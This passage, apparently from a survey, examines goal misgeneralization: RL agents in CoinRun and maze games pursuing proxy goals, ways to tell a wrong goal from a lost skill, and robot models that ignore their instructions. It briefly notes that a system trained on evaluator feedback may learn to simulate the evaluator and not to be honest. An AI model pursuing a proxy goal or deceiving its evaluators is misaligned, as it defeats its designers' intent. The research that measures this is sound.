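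The share of training levels that mattered was probably even smaller than 2%, since an agent running to the right collects some coins by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in *CoinRun* with the coin always at the end, then tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It still got the coin on 59.13% of them, apparently in passing. If the levels in the two studies are similar, such an agent would have missed the reward on at most about 41% of the levels with randomly placed coins, or less than 1% of all training levels in the 2% condition.

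Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested much smaller shares in three simple maze games. Each maze is a 13-by-13 grid in which every free cell has a 25% chance of becoming a wall. The mouse has up to 128 steps. The agent receives a stack of yes-or-no grids, one marking the walls, another the mouse, and so on, instead of a colour image.

| Environment | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Non-distinguishing levels | Distinguishing levels |
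|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | Cheese in that corner | Cheese at a random spot |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish in the same cell | Cheese and dish at separate random spots |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well as chests | 3 keys and 10 chests | 10 keys and 3 chests |

In Cheese on a Dish, the episode ends when the mouse reaches either object, so a mouse that goes to the dish first cannot get the cheese. The labels are approximate, especially in Keys and Chests, where a level with ten keys does little to penalise key collecting if all the keys lie on the way to the chests.

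Ordinary training, which draws new levels from a fixed distribution, used a distinguishing level with probability α. The values of α ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. Training lasted 200 million steps, or 400 million in Keys and Chests. Each agent then played 256 levels from the generator of distinguishing levels. These are the shares at which ordinary training began to work, with CoinRun added:

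| Environment | Smallest positive share tried | Share at which agents pursued the intended goal |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 2% | 2%, with further gains above it |
| Cheese in the Corner | 0.001% | About 10% |
| Keys and Chests | 0.001% | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | 0.001% | About 1% |

Below these shares, the maze agents still did well on non-distinguishing levels. They also did well on distinguishing levels when Abdel Sadek and colleagues scored them by the proxy goal, so their low returns came mainly from pursuing the wrong goal.

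Even a small share of distinguishing levels gave the agents many counterexamples. An episode lasts at most 128 steps, so 200 million steps contain at least 1.5 million episodes. At α = 1%, an agent in Cheese in the Corner played more than 15,000 levels from the distinguishing generator and still learned to go to the corner. This fits the theorem, in which the average loss depends on the share of such levels, not their number.

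The required share also depends on how the agent's input encodes the objects. In the main version of Cheese on a Dish, Abdel Sadek and colleagues used six input grids to mark the dish and one to mark the cheese, so that the dish would be easier to learn. With a single grid for the dish, ordinary training was fairly robust even at small values of α, and adding grids made it much more prone to goal misgeneralization. The mazes, the rewards and α were the same throughout, so the 1% figure holds only for one way of encoding the scene.

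Longer training helped a little. At α = 0.1%, agents in Cheese on a Dish gradually learned to fetch the cheese after the first 200 million steps, as expected if longer training reduces ε. At lower values of α the benefit was smaller, even after 1.5 billion steps. Methods that search for levels where the agent does badly usually worked at lower values of α than ordinary training did.

An average over 256 levels can hide which cases an agent gets wrong. For Cheese in the Corner, Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested agents on 122 levels with the same walls and starting point, moving only the cheese. Agents trained with larger values of α generally succeeded at more cheese positions, but some still failed at certain positions.

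The agents trained at α = 100% are a useful comparison because walls block off the cheese in some test levels, so even an ideal agent could not get a perfect score. They are not better in every respect, since in Keys and Chests they did worse on levels with few keys and many chests, which they had never seen in training.

### Counterexamples that cost little

Agents can fail to learn the goal even when it differs from the proxy in a large share of training levels, if following the proxy loses little reward in those levels. In their Maze game, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the upper right corner and varied the region's size. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze. But agents kept using the corner as a proxy until the region was quite large, which the researchers found somewhat surprising.

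The result seems surprising compared with CoinRun, where 2% made a large difference. Once the region contains more than a few cells, the cheese is usually outside the exact corner, so most training levels contradict the goal "go to the corner".

The likely explanation is that these contradictions barely reduce the agent's return. With the study's discount factor of 0.999, a mouse that goes to the corner first and picks up the cheese six steps later than necessary loses only about 0.6% of its return. Even if this happened on every training level, the loss would be well within a tolerance of 2%. In CoinRun, by contrast, an agent that runs past the coin can lose the entire reward.

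A broader proxy might lose no reward. A mouse that heads for the upper right part of the maze and then looks for cheese would do well on all these training levels, and we would detect its proxy only by placing the cheese in another part of the maze. A benchmark should therefore report how much reward the proxy loses on the levels that distinguish it from the goal, as well as how common those levels are.

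In Cheese in the Corner, Abdel Sadek and colleagues similarly restricted the cheese in the distinguishing levels to a square around the corner, and they varied the square's size. Ordinary training led to low returns at every size, even when the square covered the whole maze, so we cannot tell from their results how much the size matters for ordinary training.

### Can an agent fail if training never specified the goal?

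The main objection to these tests is that when α = 0, the training rewards fit the proxy goal as well as the intended one. A CoinRun agent that runs to the end of the level has therefore learned a goal that is consistent with its training data, even though the designer intended a different one.

Langosco and colleagues accept much of this. They write that goal misgeneralization is unavoidable in CoinRun and Maze if the training method's inductive biases do not match the designer's intention. An inductive bias is a tendency to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. They compare the problem to one in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour. The same behaviour may be optimal for two reward functions that call for different actions in unobserved situations.

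The problem is not specific to video games. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) makes the same point about goals in general and applies it to honesty. A system that learns from an evaluator's feedback may learn to simulate the evaluator rather than to be honest, even if every evaluation during training was correct.

A failure at α = 0 does not show that the agent overlooked anything in its training data, so the objection is correct on that point. But the test still measures the inductive bias of the training method, which matters because designers cannot remove every ambiguity in advance. The result should therefore be reported as a finding about the method, and testing a few agents may not be enough to establish it.

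In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) showed how much individual agents can differ. They simplified the maze experiment in which an agent trained on a yellow line usually chose a yellow gem over a red line. Their mazes measured 5 by 5 cells, which made it practical to train more than 1,000 agents.

In one experiment, 100 agents were trained to reach a yellow line. Only the random seed differed between them, which sets the network's initial weights and the training levels. When the agents had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, most strongly preferred the gem, as in the original study. When the line was green instead of red, many preferred the line, while others still chose the gem. Most agents remained competent in both tests.

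The cause seems to be how computers store colour. Images have red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both red and green, so an agent can learn to find the yellow line through either channel. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that agents relying mainly on the green channel went for the green line, while those relying on the red channel went for the gem. In a version with black backgrounds, an agent's choice between a red and a green line explained 56% of the variation in its choice between the gem and the red line, so the channel is an important part of the explanation but not all of it.

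Ramanauskas and Şimşek also found a flaw in the original test. Shrinking the image to the agent's resolution made lines invisible about half the time, but gems only about 20% of the time, so some agents may have chosen the gem because they could not see the line. After correcting this, they still found a preference for the gem over the red line. The effect is therefore real, but the original figure of 89% does not reliably measure its size.

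Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one highly capable agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A benchmark that trains five agents would most likely miss behaviour this rare.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied these biases more systematically. They trained 108 agents in mazes that contained one rewarded object, such as a red cross, and then trained most of the agents on a second object. They tested each agent on all 276 pairs from a set of 24 objects, with 100 episodes per pair.

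These agents never had to choose between two objects in training, yet their choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young used some of the pairs to give each object a score, and for 89.7% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often. Shape generally influenced the choices more than colour, unlike in the maze with the yellow gem. Agents trained on one object and then another also kept some preference for the features of the first. An agent's bias thus depends on the objects and on its training history, and neither study supports a general claim that agents prefer colour or shape.

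Using a small positive α answers the objection more directly. If the coin is away from the end in even 1% of training levels, fetching it earns a higher average return than running to the end. The training data then favour fetching the coin, and an agent that still runs to the end has failed to learn from them. This can happen because the difference in return may be smaller than the training tolerance (Theorem 1). A benchmark that includes both α = 0 and a small positive α can therefore measure a method's bias separately from its ability to learn from rare evidence.

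This works only for proxies that some training levels penalise. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that a different approach may be necessary if no level that distinguishes the goal from the proxy is available before deployment. One option they cite is an agent that recognises unfamiliar situations and asks an expert what to do, with a penalty for asking.

### Keeping more than one reward hypothesis

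An agent can also keep several interpretations of its reward and use new, unrewarded levels to find out where they differ. Armstrong and colleagues did this in CoinRun with an algorithm called ACE. The agent first trained with the coin always at the end of the level and recorded which situations earned a reward. It then explored 50 levels with the coin at random spots, mostly moving right, and saved images from the first 50 steps of each.

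From these images and the original rewards, ACE produced two candidate reward functions. One corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin. A "prudent" version of the agent pursued the average of the two. In another version, the researchers looked at two images, one typical of high scores under each candidate, and picked the one that showed the intended goal. The agent then trained for 100,000 steps on levels with random coins, using the chosen function as its reward. These are the results on 50,000 test levels:

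| Agent | Levels on which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Simple policy that always moves or jumps right | 55.50% |
| Standard trained agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, pursuing both candidates | 65.42% |
| ACE, after a human chose the candidate | 71.70% |

The human's choice provides only one bit of information, but the training levels could not provide it. The prudent agent managed without it because a player in CoinRun can often get the coin and then go on to the end of the level. Pursuing both goals would work less well in Cheese on a Dish, where reaching one object rules out reaching the other.

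Armstrong and colleagues' claim to have solved the CoinRun problem is too strong. Their best agent still missed the coin on 28% of levels, and they do not report how well an agent trained with the true reward on randomly placed coins would have done. The comparison with the standard agent is also uneven, because only ACE had practiced on levels with randomly placed coins. The test was not zero-shot for ACE, so a benchmark should list such methods separately.

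ACE was proprietary at the time, so the result was hard for others to check. Two years later, the method reappeared in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025).

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) describes a related method for image classification. It addresses training sets in which a misleading feature always accompanies the correct label, for instance if all the waterbirds appear in front of water. A classifier may then rely on the background and still make no training errors. The method trains several classifiers that all fit the training data, using unlabelled images to make them differ, and then selects one with the help of a small amount of extra labelled data. Someone still has to supply unlabelled images in which the feature and the label do not always go together, just as ACE needed levels with the coin away from the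 end.

*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) found that such methods are also sensitive to the network's architecture and pretraining. On two standard image datasets, using the second-best choice of architecture and pretraining instead of the best lowered accuracy by up to 20 percentage points. The best choice also depended on the unlabelled data, and training a larger number of different classifiers did not solve the problem.

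## Telling a wrong goal from a lost skill

A low return on a changed level can come from a proxy goal, a capability failure, or the level itself. The level may be harder than the training levels or impossible to solve, like the mazes of Abdel Sadek and colleagues in which walls cut the mouse off from the cheese.

Regret takes care of the impossible levels. It is the gap between the best possible return in a level and the return the agent gets:

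G(π; θ) = max V − V(π; θ)

If the mouse can't reach the cheese, the best possible return is 0, so the regret is also 0. But neither regret nor return distinguishes a stuck agent from one that heads skilfully for the wrong place, so a definition of a wrong goal also has to cover what the agent does.

### Two definitions of goal misgeneralization

Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralization when the agent earns little reward in the new environment and its behaviour looks more like the pursuit of a goal than a fixed reaction to what it observes. They take this contrast from Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018). *Agents and Devices* turns an idea of the philosopher Daniel Dennett into a calculation. Dennett held that one can explain a system mechanically or through its beliefs and goals, and that each kind of explanation suits some systems better. Orseau and colleagues describe a "device"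 by its mapping from inputs to outputs and an "agent" by the function it optimizes. They then use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each description from behaviour alone.

For a trajectory τ, the path taken in one episode, the two descriptions predict

p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over possible reward functions R

p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over possible fixed rules d

Here η is the prior probability of each reward function or rule. An agent shows goal misgeneralization if its test reward is low and, on average, p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) for its trajectories in the new environment.

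Langosco and colleagues checked this definition in a 20-by-20 grid, using scripted movements instead of trained agents. A smaller −log p means a better explanation.

| Scripted behaviour | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its usual place, takes the shortest path there | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, still goes to the old place | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
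| Unfamiliar start, wanders at random unless it meets the familiar path | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goal moved, goes to the new place | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The calculation classifies all four correctly. It rightly gives the same probability to the movements towards the old place and the new one, because both are goal-directed and only the reward shows which goal is wrong.

The wandering case was less decisive than the others. A probability of 0.0674 means odds of about 14 to 1 in favour of a device, whereas in the second row the odds in favour of an agent are in the millions. This is probably because the modelled agent heads for its goal but sometimes takes a random step, and the calculation averages over every possible rate of random steps. An agent that nearly always steps at random explains wandering almost as well as a device does.

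The result also depends on which devices one considers. In this check, a device could observe only what lay directly ahead, such as a wall or an empty cell, so it could hardly have taken the shortest route to a distant cell. A device given its position could have followed the route exactly, but there are so many such devices that each would start with a tiny prior probability.

Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to choose, and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. The scheme also does not naturally fit systems with several agents. For CoinRun and the other games, the researchers counted what the agents did.

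Shah and colleagues also require that the model could have achieved the intended goal in the test setting. They count a model as capable of a task if it needs only a little tuning to do the task well, compared with the training needed to learn it from scratch. A model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if the model does well at that goal without tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the model is capable of the intended goal but its behaviour is consistent only with some other goal.

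The simplest illustration is a flight-booking assistant that scores flights using three weights, for cost, number of stops and night travel. Changing the weights counts as brief tuning, so the assistant is capable of picking the most expensive flight even if it never does. It is not capable of minimizing the number of daytime flights, because it has no feature that counts them.

The definitions differ on how to classify an agent that acts purposefully but lacks a necessary skill. Suppose the coin is on a platform that the character can reach only by jumping back to the left, which no training level required, and the agent runs to the right-hand end of the level. Under Langosco and colleagues' definition, this is goal misgeneralization, but under Shah and colleagues' it is a capability failure unless brief tuning would enable the agent to get the coin.

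The extra condition is useful because an agent that cannot make the jump would miss the coin even if the coin were its only goal. But the condition is awkward to test. Shah and colleagues call their definition of capability provisional, and "brief" has no fixed limit. Tuning on levels with moved coins could also teach the agent both the jump and the goal, so the tester would not know which it had lacked. A cleaner check is to tune the agent on levels that require the backward jump but still have the coin at the end. If the agent then makes the jump on those levels but still runs past moved coins, a lack of skill no longer explains the misses.

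### Measures for larger games

The most direct substitute for the full calculation is to score the same episodes by both the intended goal and the suspected proxy, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues did in their mazes. High regret under the intended goal but low regret under the proxy points to goal misgeneralization. High regret under both suggests a capability failure, although the agent may be pursuing a proxy the tester has not thought of.

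Raw proxy scores are hard to interpret because a random agent also earns something. Shah and colleagues dealt with this in a game where the agent chops trees, which grow back more slowly when few are left. The intended behaviour is to chop sustainably, and the proxy is to chop as fast as possible. They rescaled each agent's score ρ:

affinity = (ρ_agent − ρ_random) / (ρ_greedy − ρ_random)

A random agent has an affinity of 0, and one that chops greedily has an affinity of 1.

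The tester also needs an equally difficult control level on which pursuing the goal and pursuing the proxy lead to the same behavior. In CoinRun, this can be the same layout with the coin back at the end. If the agent fails there too, its failure with the moved coin reveals little about its goal. In a similar comparison, Langosco and colleagues counted deaths and stuck agents on levels of the training type, and runs past the coin on levels with randomly placed coins. Their figure for capability failures therefore measures the agents' skill in familiar conditions, and would not include an agent that becomes confused only when it meets a coin in an odd place. Testing the agent on identical layouts, with the coin at the end and with it moved, would catch such a case.

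To allow for coins collected by accident, Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would collect an "invisible" coin. Even their agents trained with the coin always at the end missed it somewhat less often than this baseline, so the coin may have influenced them slightly. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and found that making the coin invisible to the trained agent barely changed its average reward over 1,000 episodes. Together, the results suggest that seeing the coin had little effect.

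Comparing an agent with others can also help tell a wrong goal from a lost skill. In another of Shah and colleagues' games, the agent gains a point for each apple and loses one when a monster catches it, while a shield destroys one monster. Shields are useful only while monsters remain. Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around. In 200-step tests, they collected more shields and fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes. A lack of skill could explain the low apple count but would not easily explain the extra shields. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200, and once the monsters were gone they picked up shields at about the rate of a random agent.

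### From 100 episodes to a verdict

The following numbers are invented to show how the measures fit together. Two CoinRun agents each play 100 layouts twice, once with the coin at the end and once with the coin moved. Agent A plays them a third time with the moved coin hidden.

| Agent and levels | Gets the coin | Reaches the end without it | Dies or gets stuck | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
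| A, coin at the end | 94 | 0 | 6 | 9.4 |
| A, coin moved | 38 | 55 | 7 | 3.8 |
| A, coin moved and invisible | 36 | 57 | 7 | 3.6 |
| B, coin at the end | 94 | 0 | 6 | 9.4 |
| B, coin moved | 38 | 9 | 53 | 3.8 |

The average reward falls from 9.4 to 3.8 for both agents, so it doesn't distinguish them. The control levels show that both can handle these layouts. When the coin moves, A misses it in 62 episodes but reaches the end in 55 of them (89%). A dies or gets stuck only slightly more often than before. B also misses 62 coins but reaches the end in only 9 of those episodes. B has a capability failure, perhaps because a coin in an unfamiliar place disrupts its behavior.

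For A, the next question is whether it tries to get the coin at all. The rescaling from the tree game works here too, with the invisible coin as the lower reference point and the control levels as the upper one:

(38 − 36) / (94 − 36) ≈ 0.03

On this scale, 0 means seeing the coin makes no difference, and 1 means the agent fetches moved coins as reliably as coins at the end. A difference of two episodes in 100 could easily be chance.

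This meets Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues also require evidence that A could have fetched the coins. Suppose that after brief tuning on other levels with moved coins, A collects 90 of the 100, while an untrained network with the same amount of practice collects 5. That would meet their condition, though the doubt about what the tuning taught would remain.

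The tester should report the three outcomes separately. If A had died in 30 episodes and run past the coin in 32, a single label would hide that it had both problems.

### Separating rival proxies

A finding that A pursues some goal other than the coin leaves open which goal that is. In Langosco and colleagues' framework, the behaviour τ shifts the odds between two candidate goals R₁ and R₂ as follows:

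η(R₁ | τ) / η(R₂ | τ) = [p(τ | R₁) / p(τ | R₂)] × [η(R₁) / η(R₂)]

If both goals predict the same path, the first ratio on the right is 1 and the odds don't change, however many episodes the tester collects. "Keep moving right" and "go to the wall at the end" predict the same path in ordinary CoinRun levels, even when the coin is moved.

A permeable end wall distinguishes the two candidate goals, because an agent seeking the wall should stop there or turn back after passing through. Langosco and colleagues' agent reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time. The true rate of running through is therefore very likely above 97%, which practically rules out the wall as the agent's destination. The test uses the character's position rather than the reward, because neither candidate is the intended goal.

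The critic's estimates of future reward were highest at the end of the level with or without a coin, so it seemed to have learned to associate reward with the wall there. In a typical run through a permeable wall, the estimate peaked just before the wall and then fell, but the agent kept running.

Langosco and colleagues also made maps of the pixels that most affected the critic's estimate. The wall stood out at least as much as the coin. However, the maps did not reliably show whether an object raised or lowered the estimate, and saw blades sometimes appeared to raise it. Comparing images with and without a coin gives better evidence because it tests the coin's effect directly.

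*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score that a tester could compute for each candidate goal. It measures how much better one can predict the agent's actions by assuming it pursues the goal, with whatever level of competence fits best, than by assuming it acts at random. In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction has an average log-probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing between two actions, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69.

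An agent scores as high for reliably avoiding a goal as for reliably pursuing it, which matters when comparing a goal with its proxy. Suppose a mouse always goes to the left corner, while the cheese is always on the right. Both "go to the corner" and "go to the cheese" then score 0.69, because the mouse always avoids the cheese. If the cheese is instead on the left half the time, the corner still scores 0.69 and the cheese scores 0. MacDermott and colleagues mention adding a sign to mark avoidance, but varying the two positions independently also solves the problem. They have demonstrated their algorithms only in small experiments, though they think the approach may scale up with neural networks.

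### KAGE-Bench: moving on without finishing

These measures are harder to apply when a test has no second destination. *KAGE-Bench* (Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues, 2026) is such a test, built on a side-scrolling platform game. It has 34 pairs of training and test conditions. The two conditions in a pair differ in one visual setting, such as the background colour or the number of lights, while the physics and the reward stay the same.

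The baseline agent uses PPO and acts on a single image, without memory. The figures below are averages over ten training runs per pair. Distance is how far the character gets in a 500-step episode, and success means covering at least 490 units.

| What changes | Pairs | Distance, training → test | Success rate, training → test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's appearance | 5 | 397 → 387 | 0.76 → 0.60 |
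| Background | 10 | 463 → 323 | 0.90 → 0.42 |
| Distracting figures and shapes | 6 | 414 → 397 | 0.81 → 0.56 |
| Lighting effects | 3 | 426 → 338 | 0.82 → 0.16 |
| Image filters | 9 | 431 → 381 | 0.83 → 0.11 |
| Colour of the platforms | 1 | 452 → 434 | 0.86 → 0.32 |

With filters, the character still covers 88% of its former distance, but the success rate falls from 0.83 to 0.11. The contrast is sharpest when all colour is removed. Distance then falls from 499 to 436, while the success rate falls from 1.00 to 0.02. This superficially resembles CoinRun, where the agent also keeps running but misses the intended goal.

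The resemblance is weaker than it looks, because there is no coin or finish line at 490 units and the episode runs until the time is up. At the default speed the character advances about one unit per step, so it can lose only about ten of its 500 steps and still reach 490 units. A character that travels 436 units has lost too much time to pass the benchmark, even if it was heading the right way throughout.

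The reward supports this reading. With the default settings, the agent gains 0.2 for each unit of new ground and loses 0.1 per time step, 10 per jump and 5 for each time step without horizontal movement. It gets no bonus for reaching 490. When the colour disappears, the return falls from −9 to −603. The 63 lost units account for only about 13 points of this drop, so nearly all the rest must come from extra jumps and from standing still. This is the behaviour one would expect from an agent that can no longer judge where the steps in the ground are.

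The most obvious proxy goal, moving right whatever the penalty, explains the failures poorly. Cherepanov and colleagues tested a fixed policy that presses right and jump at every step without using the image. It succeeded in 59% of episodes, with a return of −5,000 because of the constant jumping. An agent that had kept its skill and pursued only moving right should succeed at least as often, but the trained agent succeeded in 2% of episodes without colour. This is a capability failure, because the agent had become worse at moving right than a policy that ignores the image.

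Cherepanov and colleagues attribute the gaps to perception, and they support this with a theorem. Let O(o | s) be the probability that the game draws state s as image o. A policy π that reacts only to the current image then behaves exactly like a policy that reads the state directly:

π′(a | s) = Σ π(a | o) O(o | s), summed over images o

Changing the rendering changes only π′, so any loss of return comes from the agent's response to the images. The loss does not show whether the agent has lost a skill or is pursuing the wrong goal. An agent that had learned to seek red objects would also respond differently after a colour shift, and it might then walk competently to the wrong place. The theorem applies both to that agent and to one that can no longer navigate well.

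Retraining gives better evidence that the problem is perceptual. When Cherepanov and colleagues randomly covered parts of the training images with patches of colour, the agent did better on seven of the eight hardest pairs. With seven moving shapes that looked exactly like the character, success rose from 0.06 to 0.34. But large gaps remained, and with recoloured platforms success fell from 0.32 to 0.04. Agents trained on cropped or shifted images failed to learn the game at all, probably because they need exact positions on the screen to time their jumps.

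Some low scores may not reflect a flaw in the agent. If seven shapes look exactly like the character, a single image may not show which one the agent controls, so even an ideal policy without memory would struggle.

The averages also include training runs that never learned the game. For many pairs, the training success rate is 0.80 with a standard error of 0.13, which is consistent with eight runs that always succeed and two that always fail. These failed runs may explain why, with random colour noise, the average distance rose from 407 to 421 even though success fell from 0.80 to 0.07. The noise might have made the agents in those runs start moving. Testers looking for lost skills should first exclude the runs that fail in the training condition.

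Cherepanov and colleagues selected the benchmark's 34 pairs after a trial with the same kind of agent, to include both mild and severe gaps, so the averages do not show how fragile agents are in general. For each run, they also recorded the best value of each measure at any point in training, which makes the scores optimistic. The contrast between distance and success still holds, because a best success rate of 0.02 means the rate was no higher than that when the distance peaked.

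The evidence therefore favours a perceptual failure in the severe cases, but it does not rule out a proxy goal. The agent may have learned to make progress or to reach the right-hand edge of the world, and no KAGE-Bench level distinguishes between these goals.

The software records the character's true position, so a tester could check whether the agent stalls at steps and jumps on flat ground when it sees images without colour. The tester could also retrain only the visual layers on colourless images and leave the part that chooses actions unchanged. If the agent then succeeded again, its skill and whatever goal it had would have been intact all along.

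Detecting a proxy goal would require a second destination. One could add a flag that ends the episode and earns the reward, place it at the far right in training, and move it in the test. Cherepanov and colleagues say that such additions should count as new variants of the benchmark. A training run takes only about an hour and a half. The tester would then run the agent on the moved-flag levels, both in the original colours and without colour. An agent that runs past the flag in the original colours has a proxy goal, and if it also stalls without colour, it has a perceptual problem too. An agent that reaches the flag in the original colours but stalls without colour has a perceptual problem.

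## Robot benchmarks that change the instructed target

Robot manipulation tasks often have the second destination that KAGE-Bench lacks. For example, a table might hold a can of soup, a bottle of salad dressing and a packet of butter, and a written instruction specifies which one the robot arm should fetch. If a tester changes only the instruction, the robot's choice shows whether it uses the instruction to pick its target.

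These benchmarks test vision-language-action models (VLAs), neural networks that map camera images and a written instruction to robot movements. Developers usually start with a network pretrained on images and text, then train it to imitate recorded demonstrations rather than to earn a reward. Kondoh, Ota and colleagues (2026) point out in *CounterAlign* that imitation gives the model examples of what to do but none of what would be wrong.

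Most of the tests build on LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tasks in four suites. In the Spatial suite, the robot has to identify a bowl by its location, such as the one next to the cookie box, and put it on a plate. In Object, it puts a named grocery item in a basket. The tasks in Long have several steps. In these three suites, the robot can usually infer the task from the layout of the scene. In Goal, all ten tasks share one scene, so only the instruction indicates whether the robot should, say, turn on the stove or put a bowl on it.

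Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, note that LIBERO tests models on the tasks they trained on, with barely visible changes to where the objects start. Most VLAs succeed more than 95% of the time on this test.

### LIBERO-Plus and the reworded instructions

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed one aspect of the LIBERO tasks at a time and tested ten models. The table shows success rates in per cent for two of them. OpenVLA-OFT is a fine-tuned version of the open model OpenVLA, and π0 comes from the company Physical Intelligence. The last column gives the average loss over all ten models, in percentage points.

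| What changes | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.1 | 94.2 | – |
| Background textures | 92.4 | 78.5 | 23 |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5 | 61.0 | 25 |
| Lighting | 85.8 | 79.6 | 30 |
| Object layout | 77.1 | 70.4 | 30 |
| Image noise and blur | 76.7 | 79.4 | 40 |
| Robot's starting posture | 37.2 | 6.6 | 60 |
| Camera position | 59.7 | 15.8 | 62 |

The layout test adds unfamiliar objects to the scene and moves the target. The added objects hardly affected several of the models, including π0, but moving the target lowered their scores considerably. Fei and colleagues conclude that the models had learned where the target usually is rather than what it is.

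Rewording the instructions reduced performance surprisingly little, given how odd some of the new wording was. One instruction referred to a plate as "the flat surface used for holding food". OpenVLA-OFT might have interpreted such phrases correctly, or it might have completed the tasks without using the instructions.

Two further tests supported the second explanation. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on the Object suite with a blank instruction as it had before. In the goal-replacement test, Fei and colleagues kept the scene but changed both the instruction and the condition for success, for example from picking up the alphabet soup to picking up the tomato sauce. Success rates fell almost to zero. In recorded episodes, robots skilfully completed the old task, such as putting the soup in the basket when the instruction named the butter.

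A model that ignores its instruction is unaffected by rewording, just as an agent that runs to the right-hand end in CoinRun is robust to a new background. The per-suite results support this explanation. With reworded instructions, OpenVLA-OFT scored 99.0 on Object but 53.2 on Goal, where the task cannot be inferred from the scene. Seven of the ten models also did worst on Goal when instructions were reworded.

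Yin and Zhang (2026), in *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested reworded instructions only on the Goal tasks. The score of SmolVLA, a small model, fell from 72% to 4%, VLA-Adapter's fell from 98% to 47%, and even that of π0.5, the successor to π0, fell from 93% to 74%. Rewording is therefore informative only on tasks where the model needs the instruction.

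Training for robustness doesn't necessarily help with goal replacement. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 additional recordings, which raised its overall LIBERO-Plus score from 67.9 to 79.5. But these recordings replayed the original movements in altered scenes, and none required the robot to fetch a different object, so they added nothing that would train the model to use the instruction.

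### LIBERO-PRO: missing objects and nonsense instructions

Zhou and colleagues started with a task in which the robot has to put salad dressing in a basket. When they replaced the dressing with alphabet soup, the robot grasped the soup. When they removed the dressing without replacing it, the robot reached for the empty spot. It also fetched the dressing when the instruction was "xxx" or a random string of letters.

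These examples show that the robot's movements depend little on the instruction or on whether the target is present. They are less useful as tests of goals, because the robot has no correct object to choose. An agent whose goal is to fetch salad dressing cannot do so if there is none, and the instruction "xxx" does not specify a goal. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (2026) partly addresses this problem by pairing each impossible instruction with a valid one in the same scene, so that a tester can check whether the robot responds differently to the two.

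The scored part of LIBERO-PRO uses tasks that the robot can complete. Zhou and colleagues report that models with success rates above 90% on LIBERO fell to 0.0% when the objects' positions or the task changed. There were exceptions. For example, π0.5 still succeeded 38% of the time on the Goal suite with moved objects, while OpenVLA and π0 scored 0.

Kondoh and colleagues later ran the benchmark on newer models. These are their success rates in per cent, averaged over the four suites:

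| Model | Reworded instruction | Altered object appearance | Moved objects | Changed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 59 | 47 | 6 | 1 |
| VLA-Adapter | 91 | 74 | 0 | 20 |
| X-VLA | 83 | 79 | 6 | 17 |
| π0.5 | 95 | 86 | 27 | 25 |
| CounterAlign | 97 | 81 | 41 | 41 |

All five models perform much better when a change leaves the required movement the same than when it requires a different one. The averages also combine very different results across suites. On changed tasks, π0.5 succeeded 55% of the time in Spatial but only 10% in Object.

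In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) corrected how LIBERO-PRO delivers instructions to the models, so earlier scores for changed tasks call for some caution. The main result held after the correction, with both π0.5 and another VLA, GR00T-N1.7, scoring at least 42 points lower with moved objects or changed tasks than on the original tasks.

### What a model can do without instructions

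In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how much success on a benchmark depends on the instruction. They trained a VLA on images alone and compared it with one that also received instructions. On 24 tasks from RoboCasa, a simulated household benchmark, the model without instructions succeeded 44.6% of the time, about 93% of the other model's 47.8%.

An inequality from information theory explains why. Let v be the image, ℓ the instruction and a the action:

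I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

The left side is how much the action reveals about the instruction beyond what the image reveals. The right side is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the image. If every scene has only one instruction, the right side is 0, and a model can imitate the demonstrations perfectly without using language. If a scene has ten equally common instructions, the right side is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits.

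In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran a related test, giving no instruction to models that had been trained with one. The table shows success rates from both studies in per cent.

| Model | Spatial | Object | Long | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lian and colleagues, with instructions | 97.8 | 98.8 | 92.0 | 97.4 |
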